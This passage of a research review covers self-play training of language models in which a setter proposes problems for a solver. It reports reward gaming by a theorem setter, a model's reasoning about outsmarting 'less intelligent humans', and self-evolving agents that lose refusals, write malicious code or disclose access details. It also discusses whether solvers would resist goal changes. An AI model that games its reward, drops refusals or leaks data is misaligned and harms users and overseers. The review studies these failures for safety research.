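With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreement learned almost as well as one graded by the interpreter. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps those answers were almost always wrong. Solvers graded by the interpreter failed because the training set filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so they couldn't predict the recorded answer. In the toy language, which has no such programs, the interpreter-graded solvers stayed near their starting level.

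Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. The evidence is strong in Python, but the toy language results show that accurate marking can prevent collapse when every problem has a definite answer. The gate is also an interpreter check, so the solvers that learned from agreement still depended on an outside checker for sound problems, even though their answers were never marked from outside. R-Zero's filter relies on agreement alone, which may partly explain why its gains faded.

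In Python with the gate off, a solver rewarded for agreement unexpectedly collapsed faster when the setter's reward came from the interpreter. Pu's group suggests that this setter wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. In the toy language, however, the final score was higher with the interpreter (0.38) than without it (0.18), so the effect may not be general.

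The group also let the gate admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. They based the solver's reward on agreement and the setter's reward on the setter's own claims. With 5 per cent admitted, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy stayed at about 0.67. Test accuracy was 0.65 with 20 per cent admitted and 0.004 with 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so researchers watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

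Learning eventually stalled even with the strict gate. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals entered the training set. Pu and colleagues say this happened because the setter could no longer write enough new problems of suitable difficulty, not because of the gate. When they loosened the gate after 150 steps to admit 5 per cent of failing programs, accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under the strict gate.

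### Sound problems that teach nothing

A checker can confirm that a problem is sound without showing that it is worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. The goal was for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

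For each theorem not yet proved, the setter writes a simpler related one. The solver tries each theorem eight times and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts, except those of theorems it solves more than half the time. The setter's first score for a proposed theorem is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on it. This score is zero if s is zero or the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch.

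The system multiplies this by a second score from a guide, another copy of the same model. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero, and it is automatically zero if complexity is 3 or 4. A directly useful lemma with relevance 4, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions scores 7. The same lemma with a tangled conclusion scores nothing, however suitable its difficulty.

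The full system's projected final success rate was 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. It also proved nearly 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved, although it made about twice as many attempts. After 200 rounds it had proved more theorems than a model almost a hundred times larger, but it had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, while the larger model had four. All these figures count theorems proved at any point in training, so they measure success on a fixed list rather than on new problems.

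Without the guide, the setter did well until the solver had made about 4 million attempts. It then began to write long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". Theorems with such conclusions eventually made up more than 80 per cent of its output, compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. A statement such as "A or B or C" is true if any part of it is true, so a setter can add irrelevant parts that make it harder to prove but leave it provable. The solver proved more of the proposed theorems than before, but this practice helped less with the original ones.

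The projected success rate was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The projections typically varied by 1.1 points when the group refitted them, so the 1.6-point gap alone is weak evidence for the guide. The better evidence is that the full system led throughout training and its theorems stayed simple.

Connecting proposals to unproved theorems seems to have mattered more than the guide. When Bailey's group removed both, the setter still found difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training. The solver did better when the setter saw the unproved theorems but was never trained. It still did worse than with a trained setter and no guide, because it soon mastered the kinds of problem the untrained setter wrote.

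The guide also depends on human judgement. The researchers ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the proposed theorems, and told the guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. Its rules explicitly penalise "or" statements, so the experiment doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of bad problem. The guide doesn't learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would need to learn for the hardest targets.

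*CompassPlay* (2026) measures a problem's usefulness more directly. It compares how training on a proposed problem would change the solver with the change that would help on a set of reference problems. The setter gets a higher reward when the two changes point in the same direction. This method doesn't need a fixed list of bad features, but for coding it needs reference problems with known solutions.

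### Starting from problems that the solver can't solve

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) built on Absolute Zero and tied the setter to hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They kept 146 of 601 older problems. The starting model, several versions trained on real problems, and Absolute Zero's released model had all failed to solve any of these 146 in 100 attempts per problem.

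The setter reads one of these targets and writes an easier version, which enters training only if the solver succeeds between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. The setter then writes a harder variant of this version without seeing the target again, and the solver must succeed on it between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. One target concerned a man in iron armour who can't move when next to a magnet. Its easier version asked for the largest open area in a maze, and the harder variant allowed diagonal moves.

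Within these limits, the setter earns [4p(1 − p)]⁵ for the easier problem and 10p[(1 − p)/0.9]⁹ for the harder one, where p is the solver's success rate. The table compares these rewards with those of Absolute Zero and R-Zero before any penalty for repetition. For R-Zero, p is the share of answers that agree.

| Measured rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | GASP, easier problem | GASP, harder problem |
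|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Jana's group tested the models on 216 newer problems and measured how many they solved at least once in 20 attempts. GASP solved 33.7 per cent, compared with 31.2 for Absolute Zero, 29.7 for the starting model and 33.1 for ordinary training on real problems. Combining GASP with real problems gave 34.5 per cent.

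GASP's lead of 2.5 percentage points over Absolute Zero amounts to about five problems. GASP's score is the average of three runs, while Absolute Zero's comes from one released model from a single run. The researchers also picked the version from each GASP run that scored best on the test itself. Picking versions by their success on a single attempt left the lead almost unchanged, but it is still modest evidence that guidance helps. However, GASP trained for only about 50 rounds and was still improving when the researchers ran out of computing budget.

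GASP also solved 11 of the 146 targets in at least one of its three runs. The other methods solved none, but the researchers had chosen the targets because those methods failed on them, so the contrast exaggerates GASP's advantage. The solver often failed at the next check on a target it had just solved, which suggests that it had only a small chance of finding a solution.

The intermediate step appears to help. When the setter went directly to a hard variant, the solver reached 33.4 per cent on the test but solved only two targets. GASP also rejects proposals too similar to earlier ones. Without this rule, the average score was 33.0 per cent and results varied much more between runs, because some setters kept writing similar problems.

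No part of GASP checks whether an easier problem leads towards its target. Jana and colleagues found that the setter often copied the target's story rather than its underlying idea, and made problems harder by adding conditions. They suggest adding a judge, whose role would be much like that of Bailey's guide.

### What carries over from the robot systems

Rewarding intermediate difficulty and steering practice towards a target both work for language models too. AMIGo's setter learned far faster when it also received reward from the target task, and Bailey's setter did not help without the unproved theorems. Lack of variety is also a problem for both reinforcement learning agents and language models. Alice tended to send the swimming worm in one direction, and R-Zero's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 without its repetition penalty.

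A setter can also stop earning reward, as Alice did in the maze when Bob got ahead of her. In one of Bailey's experiments, a different training algorithm made the solver give nearly the same answer every time. Its success rates on the proposed theorems moved towards 0 or 100 per cent, where the setter earns nothing, so the setter couldn't learn.

Training the setter matters less for language models than it did for robots, at least at first. An Alice who moved at random soon limited Bob's learning, but a language model already writes varied and sensible problems without being trained as a setter. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) only filters the setter's proposals and doesn't train it, yet the method roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam. Bailey's experiments suggest that such a setter eventually limits progress in long runs.

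Bob needed demonstrations on OpenAI's robot arm, but language-model setters supply only partial demonstrations or none. Absolute Zero's setter supplies an answer without the reasoning behind it, and Bailey's setter supplies no proof. These solvers can learn without demonstrations because they sometimes succeed from the start. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the setter writes an optimisation problem and code that solves it, but the solver sees only the description and must write its own code.

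Researchers could measure the Ant's coverage by testing it on points from its whole floor, but they can't do the same for a language model because they can't list every solvable problem in mathematics or programming. They use human-made benchmarks instead, which show whether practice helped with familiar kinds of problem but not how much of the goal space the solver has mastered.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) comes closest to Alice's method. Its setter acts in a software environment that keeps track of changes, then writes a task and a check on the environment's final state. This extends self-play to long tasks, for which people would otherwise have to write the instructions and checks.

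In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a single hard programming problem whose answer the system can't check. The setter reads the target problem and writes related practice problems. For each one, it writes a program first, then bases the description and tests on that program so that they match. The interpreter checks the solver's answers, and the setter's reward is highest when half of them are correct. Unlike AMIGo, the system never uses a reward from the target task.

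The group tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter model on problems it could already solve occasionally. Without a checker for the target, practice raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points. The method didn't help when the model had almost no chance of answering correctly before practice.

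## Whether a self-proposed goal is the system's own objective

Alice, the goal-setting policy, built a tower of blocks and propped it up with the robot's arm, though nobody had asked for a tower. This alone doesn't show that the system has an objective of its own, because the goal the setter proposes is distinct from the reward it earns for proposing that goal and from the test that decides whether the solver has reached it.

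### Who supplies the goal, the reward and the test

Alice proposed the tower, but OpenAI's engineers set the 5-point reward she would earn if Bob failed to copy it and the rule that each block must end up within 4 centimetres of its place. In Goal GAN, AMIGo and Skew-Fit, the system likewise generates the goals, and people fix the reward and the test. Skew-Fit is a partial exception when its goals are images, because the network that compresses the images for comparison learns from the robot's own pictures. The robot's experience therefore affects what counts as close to the goal.

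Some language-model systems take over more of the work.

| System | Who produces the goals | Who decides what the setter earns | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | The setter | People | A rule that people wrote |
| Absolute Zero | The model | People | Python, running a program that the model wrote |
| Bailey's theorem prover | The model | People, with scores from a copy of the model that follows their instructions | The Lean proof checker |
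| R-Zero | The model | People | A majority of the solver's own answers |

Explorer-Zero goes further than these because its setter writes a separate check for each task. In all four systems in the table, people still wrote the formula for the setter's reward. R-Zero comes closest to judging itself because the inputs to its formula come from the solver's own answers.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) similarly distinguishes who supplies the goals, the feedback and the rule that updates the agent, and calls an agent self-evolving if it supplies at least one of them. The label therefore covers both an agent that only picks its practice goals and one that also grades its own work and rewrites its own memory. Jiang measures progress on goals that the agent doesn't choose, since an agent could otherwise raise its score by choosing easier ones.

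### What follows from setting goals, and from a fixed reward

A few lines of code that pick random points on the floor can also set goals for the Ant, but nobody would say the code wants the robot to reach them. Goal GAN's generator is more sophisticated, but it doesn't value the points it proposes any more than that code does. It proposes a point while the robot reaches it some of the time, then moves on to other points once the robot has mastered it. A system that valued being at that point would go there more often as it got better at reaching it.

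The setter's reward is a better candidate for an objective, because the rule behind it stays the same while the goals change. But the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the setter's network, strengthening whatever behaviour led to it. It doesn't follow that the network represents the reward or would look for other ways to get it. The difference between being trained on a reward and pursuing it hardly matters for AMIGo's setter, which can only name a tile, but it could matter a great deal for a language model that writes programs and reasons about its situation.

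A system can be unsafe even if people fixed its reward. A reward for difficult or rare goals doesn't measure harm, so it can favour harmful goals even when it works exactly as intended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, name two further risks, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

In specification gaming, a system satisfies the written rule in a way its designers didn't intend. Bailey's setter did this when it joined statements with "or" to make theorems that were hard to prove but of little use. The fault lies in the reward or the test, and engineers can correct it once they notice.

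In goal misgeneralization, the rule may be right, but the system learns a different aim that earned the same reward during training, then pursues it competently in new circumstances. Suppose Alice always leaves the plate to the left of the cup. Bob can earn full reward by learning either to copy her arrangements or to put plates to the left of cups. If he has learned the second and a person later shows him a picture with the plate on the right, he will skilfully put it on the left.

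The success test was correct in this example, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. The setter's choice of goals matters more, because a wide range of goals leaves fewer wrong aims that still earn full reward. Skew-Fit's even spread should therefore help, and an Alice who favours one direction should make misgeneralization more likely. These predictions follow from the definition, but the papers on these two systems didn't test them.

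### A solver that accepts any goal

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), becomes an ordinary single-purpose policy when g is held fixed. Sukhbaatar's group held g fixed for its four-legged robot, which then kept going in one direction, far beyond the area where it had practised. Whether the system acts as a flexible solver or as an agent with one lasting aim therefore depends on what controls g. A person, a setter, an intruder or a software fault may determine g.

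A flexible solver is safer in one respect, because people can redirect it by changing its input instead of retraining it. But this also makes it useful to anyone who can supply a goal. Skew-Fit's ideal is a policy that can bring about every possible state. If some of those states are harmful, a solver that met this ideal could produce them as reliably as the others. The solver earns reward only by reaching goals, so it never learns from practice to refuse one. Engineers would have to train refusal separately or restrict who may set the goals.

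Goal-conditioned solvers change goals routinely. Charlie gave Bob a new goal every 50 steps, and SUN drops a goal in the middle of an episode if it becomes harder to reach. But a solver that switches when its input changes may have had no way to prevent the change. The papers on Goal GAN, the setter-solver system, AMIGo, asymmetric self-play and Skew-Fit measured things like success, speed and coverage, but not whether a solver would resist a change of goal if it could.

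The way these solvers learn gives little reason to expect them to resist a change of goal. A solver could often get easier goals later by failing on purpose, but the usual algorithms credit an action only with rewards from the same episode, so easier goals in later episodes don't reinforce the failure. The incentives are less clear when one episode contains several goals. AMIGo's solver gets another goal tile if it succeeds with time to spare, so it could in principle earn more by finishing in a spot that is likely to make the next tile easy. Researchers could test for resistance by adding a switch to the grid that keeps the current goal in place, then checking whether the solver uses it more often when the next goal would be harder.

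Sigaud and colleagues expect people to steer autotelic agents by teaching them. They think an agent that decides everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They prefer a weaker form of autonomy, in which the agent chooses its own goals but a teacher can influence how it represents them or which ones it picks. Their model is a tutor who has to win a small child over from its own interests to the task at hand. On this view, engineers have to build the ability to respond to a teacher separately from the ability to set goals.

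### Whether to build systems with goals of their own

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and possible to learn from. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error when predicting the system's output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later output T′ that is harder to predict:

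E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more outputs always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and nothing new follows. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

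Hughes's group argues for open-endedness on the grounds that a superhuman system must discover things no human knows. An observer who has fully modelled a fixed dataset will learn nothing new from it, and the group thinks it unlikely that anyone could collect the right data in advance. The system must therefore propose ideas, test them and choose what to learn next. The group cites as a partial success AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, with priority for those from which it could learn most. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training and then levelled off, partly because the space of tasks was too limited.

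This is a good argument for letting systems choose what to practise, but it doesn't show that they must also choose their own purpose. Researchers can choose their own experiments while someone else decides which disease they study, and the classic setters divide the work in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues don't think that division is easy to maintain. Engineers can try to redirect an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its objective, but open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often have no well-defined objective to change. No one yet knows how to direct such a system while keeping it open-ended. Hughes and colleagues want these systems to alert people to unexpected and important results. They also point out that a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't understand what it produces, so safety and usefulness partly coincide. But this follows from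 their definition of open-endedness, and it wouldn't stop a system that people no longer understood. They acknowledge that a superhuman AI might still count as open-ended by its own standards after people could no longer follow it.

Advocates of non-agentic AI would rather build systems without goals. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty, but would not act to bring anything about in the world. They worry that an agent with almost any lasting goal has reasons to keep itself running and gain resources, and they think avoiding those incentives is safer than controlling them. Tool AI is a similar idea. However, people can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers,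 so the protection depends on how people use the system as well as how they train it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, take the opposite view and propose training a system to form its own goals, aligned with safety. They hypothesize that danger is greatest when a system combines intelligence, the ability to take consequential actions, and goals of its own. Tool AI removes the goals, but Sun and colleagues expect new objectives to be unavoidable in a changing world. They believe that safety-aligned goals could keep a system's behaviour consistent in unforeseen situations. They also concede that the goals may drift or come to serve a poor substitute for safety, so they want testers to attack the goal-formation process continually.

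They cite the Goal GAN paper for self-goals, defined as internally generated objectives that guide behaviour over time. The Ant's points fit this definition badly, since each one guides the robot for 500 steps at most. The systems also differ in the hypothesis's other two ingredients, intelligence and the ability to affect the world. The Ant has little intelligence and can affect only a simulated floor. Absolute Zero's model is far more capable, but it acts mainly through a Python interpreter that rejects certain risky packages. If the hypothesis is right, an agent that operates a whole computer and writes its own practice tasks comes closer to the dangerous combination.

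The *R²AI* plan for keeping a changing system safe has the form of a proof by induction. Let M be the set of systems that meet a defined safety standard, and A_t the system after t updates. If the first system is in M, and

A_t ∈ M implies A_{t+1} ∈ M

for every update, then the system is always in M. The logic is sound, but the second condition contains nearly the whole problem. If each update independently preserved safety with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that 1,000 updates in a row would all do so is only about 37 per cent. The plan therefore includes a way to halt the system and rebuild from a verified version, which works only if someone notices the failure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term state-transition safety for a similar requirement. Safety has to survive both the decision to accept an update and the steps that store and transform it afterwards.

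### A worrying passage in a model's reasoning

Zhao and colleagues reported an "uh-oh moment" while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Absolute Zero method. At step 132, the model's written reasoning included a plan to design an absurdly convoluted Python function whose output would be very hard to work out. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

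The model's instructions as a setter explain much of the passage, even though it sounds like a self-generated objective. The setter's prompt requests a program that demands deep reasoning, describes the exercise as an I.Q. test for a test subject, and lists difficulty of prediction among the criteria. The setter also receives a higher reward when the solver usually fails. When the model writes about outsmarting its audience, it is restating this assignment in hostile language. But nothing in the prompt calls for contempt for humans, which the model added itself.

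Zhao's group saw several such passages from the Llama model but does not report how often they occurred, so it is unclear whether they became more common during training. The group also did not check whether similar passages come from the untrained model or from one trained on human-written problems. The passage is therefore weak evidence that self-proposed problems give a model new aims. It is a better reason to read what such models write, and the group concludes that the method still needs human oversight.

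### Safety before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety directly by giving the same harmful requests to the released Absolute Zero models and the Qwen models they were trained from. The requests came from HarmBench (400), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). The coding models also received 160 requests for malicious programs. The table gives the percentage of safe responses before and after self-training, with refusals in the last column.

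| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

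All 14 comparisons show a decline. Some of the smaller declines could be chance, such as the smaller general model's drop of 18 safe responses out of 400 on HarmBench. The SALAD-Bench results cover so many requests that chance can't explain them. The decline was sharpest for malicious programs, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to one.

The starting models were base models, which hadn't yet had the usual training as assistants, so the figures don't measure how much safety a carefully safety-trained assistant would lose. Shao's group also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant that AgentGen had trained on environments and planning tasks generated by a language model, and found that it too had become less safe.

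*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) observed that no benchmark then tracked whether risks build up as an agent keeps changing itself. Shao and colleagues partly addressed this gap when they reran Absolute Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps. Safety on HarmBench trended gradually downwards over 200 steps.

They then tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by generating practice tasks based on its recent failures and making them harder as it improves. After this training, the share of safety tests with an unsafe result rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. It rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent on tests involving phishing websites, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent on those involving CAPTCHAs. In one example, a user asked the agent to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The agent refused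 before training but carried out the request afterwards.

The overall rise partly reflects greater skill. SEAgent's success on ordinary tasks in a code editor went from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent, and an agent that finishes more of the tasks it starts will also finish more unsafe ones. But Shao's group also measured how often the agent intended something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded, and this rose in most categories. Greater skill can't explain the lost refusals either, because the agent already knew how to refuse.

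### Whether the self-proposed tasks were to blame

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the safety loss in the smaller Absolute Zero coding model. Its self-generated problems and solutions were ordinary programming exercises with no explicitly harmful content, so it had probably not learned bad behaviour from them. The group then used all the correctly solved problems for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate stored solutions. Safety on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent after the original self-play. The loss can therefore occur without interaction between setter and solver.

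Both versions used self-written problems, however. The ablation doesn't include the most useful comparison, which is the same amount of reinforcement learning on human-written problems. Suitable models already exist, because Zhao's group compared its own work with models that other researchers had trained this way from the same general Qwen model, using human-collected mathematics problems. If those models showed a similar decline on the HarmBench requests, the self-written problems would not be the cause.

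Other evidence suggests this outcome is likely. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, possibly because safety training changes the model only superficially. Shao and colleagues also tested agents that practised on tasks from people and changed without updates to the model's weights. The similarly named SE-Agent, a coding agent, worked on real software problems and kept notes on successful strategies. AFlow rearranged the steps a model follows in human-written programming exercises. The table compares them with Absolute Zero on the same 160 requests for malicious programs.

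| System | Source of the practice tasks | What changed | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, smaller coding model | The model | The weights | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| SE-Agent | People | The notes in its memory | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| AFlow | People | The order of steps | 36.3% → 5.6% |

These systems differ too much for the sizes of the drops to be compared. But SE-Agent and AFlow proposed no tasks and still lost much of their tendency to refuse. In all three systems, the feedback measured whether the work succeeded, and none of it favoured refusing a harmful request. The robot's solver is in a similar position, because it earns reward only by reaching its goals.

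In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing an assistant's safety before and after it revises itself doesn't show which change caused a failure. They gave AI assistants a simulated user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. One copy of each assistant could revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, and a paired copy could not. Users set all the tasks, and the model's weights never changed.

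A program searched for later tasks on which the copy that could change itself behaved unsafely while its twin did not, and a language model judged whether an earlier revision had caused the failure. In a typical case, an assistant learned from feedback to be more thorough and then disclosed access details that a later task didn't require. Because the program searched for this pattern, its results show that such failures happen but not how often. The copies that revised themselves in these cases usually completed more of the later tasks than their twins did. Their revisions thus made them more capable but also led to unsafe behaviour, although these assistants never chose a goal.

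Das and colleagues also found that the difference between the copies was visible in their written reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning prevented some of the unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, which supports reading what such systems write.

A loss of safety may be partly reversible. Shao and colleagues briefly trained the smaller general Absolute Zero model on 1,000 safety examples. Its rate of safe responses on HarmBench, which had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent, rose to 62.75 per cent. This correction required outside examples and human supervision, so the model no longer learned entirely from its own problems.

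### Setters that write attacks

A setter can also help train the solver to behave safely. The setter writes requests or situations meant to make the solver misbehave, and the solver earns reward for responding safely. As the solver improves, the setter has to find new weaknesses. Absolute Zero's reward, by contrast, does not include safety.

Sun and colleagues make practice against an attacker a central part of *R²AI*. The attacker produces difficult cases, a fast model filters out familiar threats, a slower one reasons about the rest, and a verifier decides whether the final response was safe. The system stores each attack and its outcome for further training. The attacker would also learn from problems found in actual use, to keep the practice realistic. The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment that measures how much safer the solver becomes.

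The content of the proposed goals is a poor guide to how training affects the solver, so researchers have to measure that effect separately. A setter that proposes hostile goals may still make the system as a whole safer. Absolute Zero's models became less safe, even though the proposed goals were harmless programming exercises.

The weaknesses of other setters would carry over. An attacker that earns reward for any success could keep repeating one effective attack, as Alice kept sending the worm in one direction, so its training also has to encourage variety. If the verifier wrongly accepts a harmful answer, the solver learns to give more answers like it. A solver could also score perfectly by refusing everything, unless training also rewards it for answering ordinary requests well. A good attacker is itself dangerous, so its developers would have to keep it from anyone who might use it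 against other systems.
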